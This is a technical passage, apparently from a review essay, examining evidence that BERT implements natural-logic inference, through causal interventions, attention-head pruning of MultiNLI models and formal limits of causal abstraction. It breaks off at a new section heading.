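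This is much stronger evidence than the cliques of 2020. The score covers swaps sampled from the whole dataset rather than from a subset chosen for its good results. Negation is also a separate variable, so its value can come from a different input than the word relation. A state that stored only the final answer could not pass this test, because it would have no separate record of negation to swap. The figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that Geiger and colleagues used to train the rotation.

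### Whether the state stores a relation or two words

INFER's *lexrel* holds only the relation between two words, not the words themselves. Geiger and colleagues checked whether the 256 coordinates for the word relation also hold only the relation or something more detailed.

They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within those 256 coordinates, to find 128 that represent the identity of one of the two words. Suppose the premise has "dogs" and the hypothesis has "mammals", and the 128 coordinates are copied from an input whose hypothesis has "pugs". If these coordinates store the word's identity, BERT should behave as if the hypothesis had "pugs", so the relation should change from *forward* to *reverse*. BERT's labels matched such predictions 98% of the time, and 97% of the time with smaller sets of coordinates.

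Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT's apparent representation of the relation is a "data structure" that holds the two words. For comparison, they trained a small network to judge whether two pairs either both contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. Using DAS, they found coordinates that represent whether the first two objects are equal. Their search for an object's identity within these coordinates reached only 50–51% accuracy, about chance. This network seems to compute the relation and discard the objects, whereas BERT seems to keep the words.

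The finding does not make the 100% wrong, but it means that the figure does not show that BERT has compared the two words by layer 9. The claim that BERT matches INFER depends on a map that translates BERT's states into values of *lexrel*. This map can translate a state that contains "pugs" and "dogs" into *forward* and a state that contains "trees" and "elms" into *reverse*, even if BERT has not yet compared the words. INFER is still a correct high-level description of how the label responds to swaps in that case, but the comparison is part of the map.

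BERT's last three layers must still compute the label from the words. They might compare the words and reverse the result under "not", as INFER does, or they might look up the correct label that BERT learned for each pair of words, with and without negation. A model that used such a lookup would also pass the swap test, since its label depends only on the two words and on whether "not" is present. The perfect score supports the claim that BERT keeps the contribution of the words separate from that of negation and can recombine them across inputs. It doesn't establish whether BERT ever has a state that represents only the relation between the words, which a single rule then reverses.

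The evidence that the coordinates store words also has a weakness, because coordinates that stored only how general each word is would often pass the same test. INFER has no output for unrelated words such as "car" and "tree", so Geiger and colleagues always chose replacement words that are more general or more specific than the word they are paired with. Suppose the premise has "dogs" and the copied coordinates come from an input with "animals" in its hypothesis. "Animals" was probably the more general word in that input too, so both inputs would have the relation *forward*, and copying only the relation would give the same label as copying the word.

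The equality task does not have this problem, because whether two objects match does not determine whether one of them matches a third. The contrast between 98% and 51% may therefore partly reflect the difference between the tests. Words such as "dogs", which can be the general word in one pair and the specific word in another, would be a better check. If the coordinates come from "pugs → dogs" and the new premise has "animals", the output should be *reverse* if the coordinates store a word and *forward* if they store a relation.

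### Training a network to follow the procedure

Instead of looking for a procedure in a finished network, researchers can train the network to have it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their method *interchange intervention training*. They decide in advance which state should play the role of which variable. In each training step they swap that state between two inputs, make the same swap in the procedure, and adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the procedure's. The quantity to minimise is

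Σ Loss(procedure's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

over all pairs of inputs. If this sum reaches zero, every term in it is zero, so the network matches the procedure on every swap.

Ordinary training does not guarantee this, even for a network that never makes a mistake. In one example, a two-neuron network computed "and" correctly for all four inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong result. A single training step on one of the swaps corrected all six.

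Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base on MQNLI, this time without labelled subphrases. They chose the relation between the two verb phrases with their objects, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", and assigned it to the state above the verb of the first sentence. Each pass over the data used a million swaps. Accuracy on ordinary examples and interchange intervention accuracy were both close to 100% when the relation was assigned to layer 6 or later. Assigning it to the first few layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because BERT needs several layers to combine the words of each phrase before comparing the two.

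BERT can therefore learn to carry out at least this part of natural logic in the intended way, representing a relation between phrases in one place and choosing a label that depends on it. The result does not show that BERT learns to do this by itself.

Geiger and colleagues trained a second model on new sentence pairs, made by moving verb phrases from the text of one example to another, without swapping any hidden states. It labelled every evaluation example correctly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. Two copies of the same network can thus give the same correct answers while only one of them follows the procedure at the chosen location. The second model might compute the same relation at a different location, or spread it over several states, so the low score does not prove that it solved the task by shortcuts.

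### The training behind each result

These four experiments used models that had seen very different data:

| Year | Training before the experiment | Variable | Agreement with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SNLI, then negated MoNLI pairs | Word relation | All swaps within subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 out of 2,678 examples |
| 2021 | MQNLI with labelled subphrases | Object noun phrase relation | All swaps within a subset of 383 out of 1,000 examples |
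| 2022 | MQNLI with swaps of hidden states | Relation between verb phrases | About 100% of swaps |
| 2023 | MultiNLI, then MoNLI | Word relation and negation | 100% of swaps at layer 9 |

Only the 2023 model had trained on MultiNLI, and its further training on MoNLI rewarded the behaviour that INFER describes. Agreement also tends to be higher where the model was trained more directly on the procedure, most clearly in the 2022 study.

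The behavioural tests suggest that a model trained only on MultiNLI does not reverse word relations under "not". If so, a better starting hypothesis than the full INFER procedure is a version without the last step, which finds the relation and returns it unchanged. This version predicts that copying a *forward* relation into another pair gives entailment whether or not that pair is negated, whereas the full procedure predicts neutral for the negated pair.

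The 2023 experiment began with a public copy of BERT that had been trained on MultiNLI but not yet on MoNLI, so researchers could run this test on the same network before and after MoNLI training. If the same coordinates encoded the word relation both times, the MoNLI examples probably taught BERT to reverse a relation it was already using. If the coordinates encoded it only afterwards, the MoNLI training probably created both the variable and the rule for "not".

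## Pruning and removing attention heads

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) is the closest look inside a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI alone. The researchers removed different parts of one copy of BERT-base to make many pruned versions, and found the same nine attention heads in all of them, including versions that fail on HANS completely. Several of these heads match words that occur in both sentences, which looks like the overlap heuristic. Yet removing three of the nine from the full model lowers its accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped from 86.7% to 3.6%.

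### Heads that seem dispensable

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ablated, or switched off, attention heads in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MultiNLI by setting their output to zero. Removing a single head usually made little difference, and they could remove about 40% of the heads together without a noticeable loss. They chose which heads to remove by estimating the importance of each head *h*:

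*I*ₕ = average of |∂*L*/∂*ξ*ₕ|

Here *L* is the model's loss on an example, and *ξ*ₕ multiplies the head's output, with 1 leaving the head on and 0 turning it off. The score is high if a small change in *ξ*ₕ would change the loss a lot.

Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing heads by MultiNLI accuracy. They found similar effects on the matched and mismatched sets and concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. But so few MultiNLI pairs depend on sentence structure that removing a head essential for recognising swapped subjects and objects could barely change accuracy.

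### Learning which parts to remove

Bhaskar and colleagues gave a switch to each of BERT's 144 heads and to each of its 12 feed-forward layers, the small networks that follow attention. If *a* is a component's normal output and *ā* its average output over the training data, the pruned network uses

*za* + (1 − *z*)*ā*

A component with *z* = 1 works as usual, and one with *z* = 0 always outputs the average. This replacement, called *mean ablation*, removes what the component contributes about the particular input but still gives later layers roughly the values they usually receive. Setting the output to zero could give them unusual values.

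There are far too many combinations of 156 switches to try them all. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022), which aimed to make models smaller and faster. It lets the switches take values between 0 and 1, adjusts them by gradient descent, and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

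KL(full model, pruned network) + *λ*₁(*t* − *s*) + *λ*₂(*t* − *s*)²

The KL divergence measures how much the pruned network's label probabilities differ from the full model's, so the search rewards agreement with the full model even when the full model is wrong. The other terms push the share of removed components, *t*, towards a target, *s*. The search also uses random numbers, so each seed can produce a different pruned network.

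### Different pruned networks from one model

Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a copy of BERT that is unusually good at HANS. It gets 86.7% of the non-entailed swaps right, more than any of the 100 copies that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained. They focused on the four sentence types it handles best: swaps, prepositional phrases, clauses introduced by words like "if", and clauses after verbs like "believed". Its accuracy on many other types stayed low throughout training, so pruning it can't explain how a model would learn them.

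They pruned this copy with 12 seeds, first removing 50% of the components and then 70%.

| Network | MultiNLI | Subject and object swapped | Clause under "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| 50% removed, network 5 | within 3 points of full model | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| 50% removed, network 8 | within 3 points of full model | 41.4% | 18.0% |
| 70% removed, all 12 networks | 74–76% | near 0% for nearly all | near 0% for nearly all |

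With half their components removed, the 12 networks have almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" clauses ranges from 4.1% to 50.2%. Fine-tuned copies of BERT vary in the same way, but these networks all come from a single copy. Networks 5 and 8 also show the trade-off between constituent and lexical overlap pairs that Juneja and colleagues found across copies. Network 5 is more accurate than the full model on the "if" clauses, so some of the components removed from it must have made the full model less accurate on them.

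Networks pruned by 70% answer "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe them as behaving like pure heuristics. That description fits their answers on HANS better than those on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI they score about ten points more than a model that just adds up word vectors, so they must be doing more than counting shared words.

It also doesn't follow that the full model labels most MultiNLI pairs by heuristics, because a simplified network can agree with the original on familiar inputs and still work differently. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, then compressed the vectors that determine attention, keeping as few as four dimensions. The compressed models matched nearly all of the originals' predictions on familiar bracket patterns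 but diverged considerably on new ones, which the originals handled almost perfectly. Simplification may also destroy difficult features first. In an experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two dimensions of a network's representation preserved an easy feature perfectly, while accuracy on a hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

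### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

Training may produce several separate subnetworks, some that use heuristics and some that use a better rule, with the model generalising if one with a better rule comes to determine its predictions. This could explain why the full model does better on HANS than its sparse versions. Bhaskar and colleagues took this *competing subnetworks* hypothesis from *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023), which studied a much simpler task. A network received 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and had to learn that the label was the product of three of them. It soon fitted all the training examples but scored near chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. At the same time, the number of hidden neurons needed to reproduce its predictions fell from a large share of the original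 1,000 to six or eight, as a small subnetwork that computed the product replaced a large one that did not generalise.

BERT's HANS accuracy also rises long after its MultiNLI accuracy has levelled off, so the same explanation might apply. If it does, the pruned networks that partly succeed on HANS should use different heads from the networks that fail. The model's *effective size* (the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs about as well as the whole) should also fall as the model improves. Alternatively, BERT may first learn a core of simple features and then add heads that build on them. In that case, the successful and unsuccessful networks should share heads, and the effective size should grow.

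The results favour a shared core. Nine heads occur in all 24 pruned networks. If each of the 12 sparsest networks had kept 30% of the heads at random, they would be expected to share fewer than 0.0001 heads. The heads that survive most often when 50% are pruned also tend to survive when 70% are pruned (a rank correlation of 0.82). The same nine heads appear when Bhaskar and colleagues prune the model as it was just before its HANS accuracy began to rise.

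Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Every search was set up to match the same model, so the searches would tend to keep the same useful heads even if a second solution existed elsewhere. They also never removed a feed-forward layer, although the method allowed it. These layers hold about two thirds of the weights in BERT's 12 layers, and this method would not detect any competition inside them.

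Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the model at successive points in training and measured its effective size, meaning the size of the smallest network whose accuracy was within 3 points of the full model's. On HANS, effective size rose steeply as the model improved. Part of this rise follows from the definition, because early in training the model gets almost none of the non-entailed pairs right, and a tiny network that always predicts "entailment" matches that score. Merrill and colleagues required the smaller network to reproduce every prediction, so their measure doesn't have this problem. The better evidence for BERT is that effective size also grew on an equal mixture of MultiNLI and HANS, where a trivial network would not come within 3 points of the full model, while it stayed roughly constant on MultiNLI alone.

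### What the nine heads attend to

Four of the nine heads attend mostly to words repeated across the two sentences. For example, at "doctor" in the hypothesis, they put most of their weight on "doctor" in the premise, even if the word has moved from subject to object. Other core heads in the early layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in later layers are harder to describe, but they often attend to the separator between the sentences.

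These patterns suggest what the heads compute, but they are weak evidence of how the model uses it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets that fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required proper nesting. Models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns from models with the most common kind of these heads, the models followed the nesting rule more often, so the patterns had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

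It is also unclear how specific the nine heads are to this copy of BERT. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT after fine-tuning it with five different seeds and found that the surviving heads varied widely. Agreement between seeds was only 0.15–0.32 across nine tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bhaskar and colleagues varied the pruning seed but not the fine-tuning seed. However, they also pruned a second BERT model, trained to recognise duplicate questions in the QQP dataset, and found a core of eight heads, five of which were also in the MultiNLI core. Since the two models share only their pretraining, those five heads may have matched words before any fine-tuning.

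### Removing the core from the full model

If the core heads applied the heuristic and other heads did something better, removing the core heads should improve accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of the nine core heads individually from the full model, and then three of them together. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Removed | MultiNLI | Swaps | Prepositional phrases | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
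|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
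| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| Layer 2 head 5, layer 3 head 7 and layer 4 head 0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 lowers accuracy by 41 points on swaps but by only 0.4 points on MultiNLI, so the head would count as dispensable by the standard of Michel and colleagues. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their bracket models, where ablation lowered performance by 0.6 points on familiar strings but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

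The most natural explanation is that a model has to match words before it can notice that they have changed roles. To reject "The president advised the doctor" as a consequence of "The doctor advised the president", it has to connect the two mentions of "doctor" and then compare their positions or grammatical roles. A heuristic can stop after matching the words, but a valid procedure also has to match them, which fits the probing results of Mendelson and Belinkov. Both heuristics and reasoning can therefore use the output of these heads, so it makes little sense to classify the heads as one or the other.

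The results also make "heuristic core" a slightly misleading name. Without the three heads, the model wrongly predicts entailment for about 96% of the swaps, so its bias towards entailment must come from somewhere else, perhaps the later core heads or the feed-forward layers. Bhargava and colleagues found that BERT shifts towards predicting entailment when its input is garbled, and damage to the early layers might have a similar effect. Removing three other heads from the same layers would be a useful comparison, since the average for heads outside the core comes only from removing one head at a time.

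Bhaskar and colleagues also propose that heads outside the core compute more complex features from the core's output. They point out that removing three heads together does more harm than the sum of removing each one separately. This holds for swaps, where the joint drop is 83.1 points and the single drops add up to 75.8, but not for "if" clauses, where the joint drop is 12.9 points and the single drops add up to 21.1. Nobody has identified the additional heads or traced the path from the core to the final label, so the study did not find a complete *circuit*, a set of connected components that explains a behaviour from input to output. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) offers a finer method that removes individual connections between components, but in large models the circuits it finds can still have hundreds of connections.

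### Deleting a shortcut

Removing core heads is evidently a bad way to make this model more robust. The best single removal, head 10 of layer 10, raises accuracy on "if" clauses from 33.0% to 41.1% but lowers it by 1.8 points on MultiNLI and 2.0 on swaps. Head 11 of layer 8 is the only one whose removal helps on all four sentence types, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, but removing it lowers MultiNLI accuracy even more.

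Removing attention heads can work when the shortcut they use has no other purpose. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. Adding the misleading name to a test review lowered accuracy by 30 points on average. After they disabled the heads in later layers that responded to the names, the drop was 6 points, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The actors' names don't help a model classify reviews correctly, but matching words does help it judge entailment, often considerably.

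*A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this, but its pruning method can itself teach a network the task. The study took BERT-base models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, kept the weights fixed, and used HANS examples to train a separate switch for each of 84 million weights. With 20–70% of the weights removed, the networks scored nearly 100% on HANS and almost as well as the full model on MultiNLI. The same method turned a pretrained BERT with no fine-tuning into a competitive MultiNLI model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads partly because pruning single weights can produce a network that behaves nothing like the original.

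Liu and colleagues also trained switches without HANS examples, using a loss that discounts pairs a simple overlap model can already solve:

−log softmax(log *p* + log *p*ᵦ), taken at the correct label

Here *p* is the pruned network's prediction and *p*ᵦ is the overlap model's. If *p*ᵦ is already confident and right, making the same prediction lowers the network's loss only slightly. This method also improved HANS accuracy, but by much less.

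### RoBERTa, GPT-2 and later work

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the study on RoBERTa-base, which scored 87.5% on MultiNLI and 99.4% on swaps. Twelve networks with half the components removed scored 84.1–85.8% on MultiNLI but ranged from 46.0% to 87.0% on swaps. The twelve networks shared 11 heads, and effective size again grew with HANS accuracy. Removing a single head did less damage than in BERT. The largest drop in accuracy was on prepositional phrases, from 93.2% to 73.9%.

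GPT-2 fits the account less well. It learned only one of the non-entailed sentence types to any extent, the "if" clauses, with 47.4% accuracy. Its sparser pruned networks did better on these, averaging 33.9% with 60% of the components removed and 26.9% with 40% removed. But they did worse on two types of entailed pair, where accuracy fell from 98.1% to 85.3% and from 92.0% to 79.9%. Some of the 12 shared heads also seem to reduce accuracy on the "if" clauses, since removing one of them raised it to 57.6%, while removing either of two others lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has heuristics for contradiction as well as entailment. They also warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

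Later research has moved to other tasks and models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a pattern much like that of BERT's core. When a sum is written in words, models that do not use their circuit for numerals almost always fail, but using it does not guarantee success. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* strengthened heads instead of removing them. Multiplying the output of heads involved in one kind of long-distance grammatical dependency by 1.5 raised the HANS accuracy of Gemma 3 1B by only 2.6 points, to 54.9%.

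## Formal limits on what an intervention can prove

A perfect score on swaps of hidden states shows that a network matches an algorithm under one particular translation between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. The theorem does not cover rotations, the only translations allowed in the BERT experiments, so those results can still be informative. But a rotation has far more freedom in BERT than in the small networks where Geiger and colleagues checked that their method does not find structure that isn't there. They report no such check for BERT.

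### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the formal version of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. It requires an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from that part. Some of the network can stay unassigned. If τ is the function that reads the algorithm's values from the network's, then algorithm *H* is an abstraction of network *L* when, for every input *x* and every intervention *I* ← *i* on the aligned parts,

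τ(*L* with *I* ← *i*, run on *x*) = *H* with τ(*I* ← *i*), run on τ(*x*)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating first and then changing the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker, graded version of this requirement that covers only swaps between real inputs and compares only the final outputs.

The two-neuron "and" network from the 2023 study shows how much depends on the alignment. The algorithm has one variable for each input, and the test fails if these variables are aligned with the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂. Rotating the state by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

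*y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂

*y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂

The input (0, 1) produces *h* = (−0.34, 0.94), which the rotation turns into *y* = (0, 1). To repeat the failed swap, we set *y*₁ to 1, its value for the input (1, 1), and rotate back. This gives *h* = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, which exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the *alignment map*, the function that turns neuron values into new coordinates.

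*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same two models can be aligned in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues rests on five assumptions:

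- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each label has some hidden state that makes the network choose it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption, which sounds the most doubtful, with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. They prove this for all the token states of a layer together and only conjecture it for a single token. The 2023 BERT experiment swapped only the CLS state, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

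The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task. A BERT model that mislabels the negated MoNLI pairs cannot match INFER perfectly under any map, because their labels for those pairs differ even without a swap.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. The map gives every ordinary hidden state new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate on its own identifies the state. A variable's value can then be looked up from any one coordinate. Swapping a coordinate creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can be defined to send that combination back to any unused hidden state. The proof uses one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a state is always available, because uncountably many states lead to each label and only countably many combinations need a state.

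For INFER, the recipe might assign 17 to every coordinate of the state for "pugs → dogs" and 42 to every coordinate of the state for "not trees → not elms". Copying the *lexrel* coordinate from the first state into the second gives a combination with 17 in that coordinate and 42 in all the others. The lookup table lists 17 as *forward* and 42 as negated, so INFER's answer is neutral, and the map translates the combination into a state that BERT labels neutral. BERT passes the test, but the map computed the relation, detected the negation and reversed the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting.

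A much simpler map can also mislead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that should check whether each of two pairs matches and then compare the results. A variant stores only the first pair's result and the final answer. It never checks the second pair separately, but a map can define "the second pair matches" by comparing the two stored values, and the variant then passes as the original circuit.

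INFER has the same weakness. Suppose a network stores only whether "not" is present and a memorised label for the whole pair, with nothing about the word relation. A map can define the relation as the label, reversed when "not" is present. Every swap of this invented variable will then change the label as INFER predicts. However, this map is not a rotation, and if the state held only those two items, each as a single number, no rotation could do the same. Allowing only rotations therefore excludes some of the false positives that matter most for BERT.

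### Experiments with more flexible maps

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with linear maps like those in the BERT study.

Sutter and colleagues mainly used the 2023 equality task on two pairs of objects. Geiger and colleagues had tested linear maps on this task, and accuracy reached up to 100% at the first layer but only about 50%, or chance, at the third. Sutter and colleagues saw a similar decline with linear maps, but their non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. The apparent discovery that the network holds the two equality relations in its early layers therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

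For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. This algorithm stores the first object unchanged and leaves all the computation to the last step. The low accuracy seems to come from the map's limited capacity. The non-linear map fitted over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models. In the task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names recur. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve this task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step. Sutter and colleagues could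 also align the algorithm with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though the alignment was less accurate after full training than before training.

A model that fails the task can still pass the swap test because a swap between two different inputs usually creates a state the model has never been in. A flexible map can set that state so that the model outputs whichever name the algorithm requires.

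### The non-linear representation dilemma

Some networks store information non-linearly, so banning non-linear maps is not an easy solution. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A rotation, which is linear, would miss a variable stored this way. In 2025, they knew of no similar case in a pretrained large language model, perhaps partly because most searches assume linearity.

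Researchers may therefore miss real structure if they allow only linear maps, but will find structure everywhere if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers faced the same problem when they debated how powerful a probe should be.

Sutter and colleagues' best evidence in favour of linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. This is equivalent to "*b* and (*a* or *c*)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first formula and another follow the second, and then tested each network for both.

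| Network trained to follow | Linear map, same formula | Linear map, rival formula | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the formulas |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, but non-linear maps could not. The comparison somewhat favours linear maps, though, because training had placed each variable in a fixed set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. In a network trained without that constraint, the variables might be harder for a linear map to find.

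Testing the map on new inputs is another possible safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on different names, it failed on the random Pythia model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This is a good way to expose a map that has memorised particular words. It would not necessarily reveal which algorithm a trained network uses, since the non-linear maps in the table fitted both formulas even on inputs they had not seen.

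### Rotations of random networks

Geiger and colleagues had already tested whether a rotation could find structure in a network that has none. They froze networks with random weights, which scored at chance (50%) on the equality task, and searched for rotations that would make swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. In small networks, the search did not make swaps match the predictions more often, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

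They conclude that the method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The result for small networks supports this, but the rise in large ones shows that even a linear map can exploit random structure when there is enough of it to search.

It is hard to say which side of that line BERT falls on. For the equality network, Geiger and colleagues fitted a rotation of 16 numbers, which has 120 adjustable angles, to 640,000 swaps. For BERT, they fitted a rotation of 768 numbers, which has 294,528 angles, to 24,000 swaps, or 10,000 when the algorithm had a single variable. Not every angle affects the outcome of a swap, but the search in BERT still had far more freedom and far less data to constrain it.

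### Dormant pathways

Even with a simple linear map, an intervention can also produce a false positive by activating a normally dormant pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of a hidden state can activate such a pathway, which then changes the output as expected.

Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary input, and the network computes its real answer elsewhere. If we replace the component of (−1, 0) along the direction halfway between the two axes with that of (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output may change as if this state controlled the feature, even though neither number does so in ordinary use.

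Makelov and colleagues conclude that such swaps need additional evidence, not that they are useless. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Geiger is also an author of a later version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

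The definition matters because the dispute about BERT is over how the model reaches its answers on ordinary sentences. If the aim is only to control a network, a swap that reliably changes the output is enough, however it works. But a swap that works through a route nothing else activates doesn't explain how BERT labels ordinary sentences. One check would be to replace the *lexrel* coordinates with their average and see whether BERT can still label ordinary pairs. If it can, BERT might not normally use those coordinates, or it might have a second copy of the information.

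### Whether a match explains anything

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and place it in a line of philosophical "triviality arguments", associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, according to which loose definitions of computation make every physical system compute everything. The theorem shows that this problem remains if any map between system and algorithm is allowed, even under stricter definitions that had seemed to avoid it by requiring the causes to match as well as the sequence of states.

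They respond by keeping a permissive definition of implementation but denying that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A permissive map still gives real control over the network, at least in principle. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, and an algorithm explains the network well if it helps to predict that. They cite Huang and others (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task. A variable stored in a form that the network uses is more likely to help with such predictions than one that exists only in a complicated map.

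This answer is reasonable, but it means that a perfect swap score is not enough to establish which algorithm a network runs. It also makes the choice of test sentences crucial for BERT, because a swap test can provide evidence for INFER over a list of memorised labels only if it includes pairs that are not on the list.

### Controls in the BERT experiments

The 2020, 2021 and 2022 studies did not learn an alignment map, so the theorem's loophole does not apply to them. The first two did have a different kind of freedom, because they searched for the best locations and subsets. The 2021 study also compared rival programs.

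The 2023 study is the one that learned a map, and its controls were stronger for the equality network than for BERT:

| Control | Equality network | BERT on MoNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Only rotations allowed | yes | yes |
| Rival that stores one object or word | 49–55% | 88–96% |
| Accuracy also tracked on unseen swaps | yes | yes |
| Same search in an untrained network | yes | not reported |

In the equality network, the rival algorithm did no better than chance, so the main algorithm's success is informative. In BERT, the rival did nearly as well as INFER, which fits the finding that the *lexrel* coordinates may hold the words themselves. The other alternative tested on BERT was INFER with the word relation as its only variable, which is part of the same hypothesis, not a rival to it. Geiger and colleagues did not test an algorithm that compares how general two words are without checking whether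 they are related.

They also compared the rotations with a brute-force search over groups of neurons. The nine accuracies they list for that search in BERT are identical to the nine for the equality network, which looks like a copying error, so this baseline can't be used as evidence.

The unseen swaps are a useful check on overfitting, but Geiger and colleagues do not describe keeping any words out of the training swaps. MoNLI is already split by vocabulary, so a test like the Pythia one with new names would be easy to run.

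The most useful model for the missing control would be the public MultiNLI model before its MoNLI training. If that model ignores "not" and a rotation still achieved high accuracy for INFER, the rotation itself would have to be supplying the reversal. The 100% after MoNLI training would then be much weaker evidence about the model.

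## What the BERT results say about reasoning in larger language models

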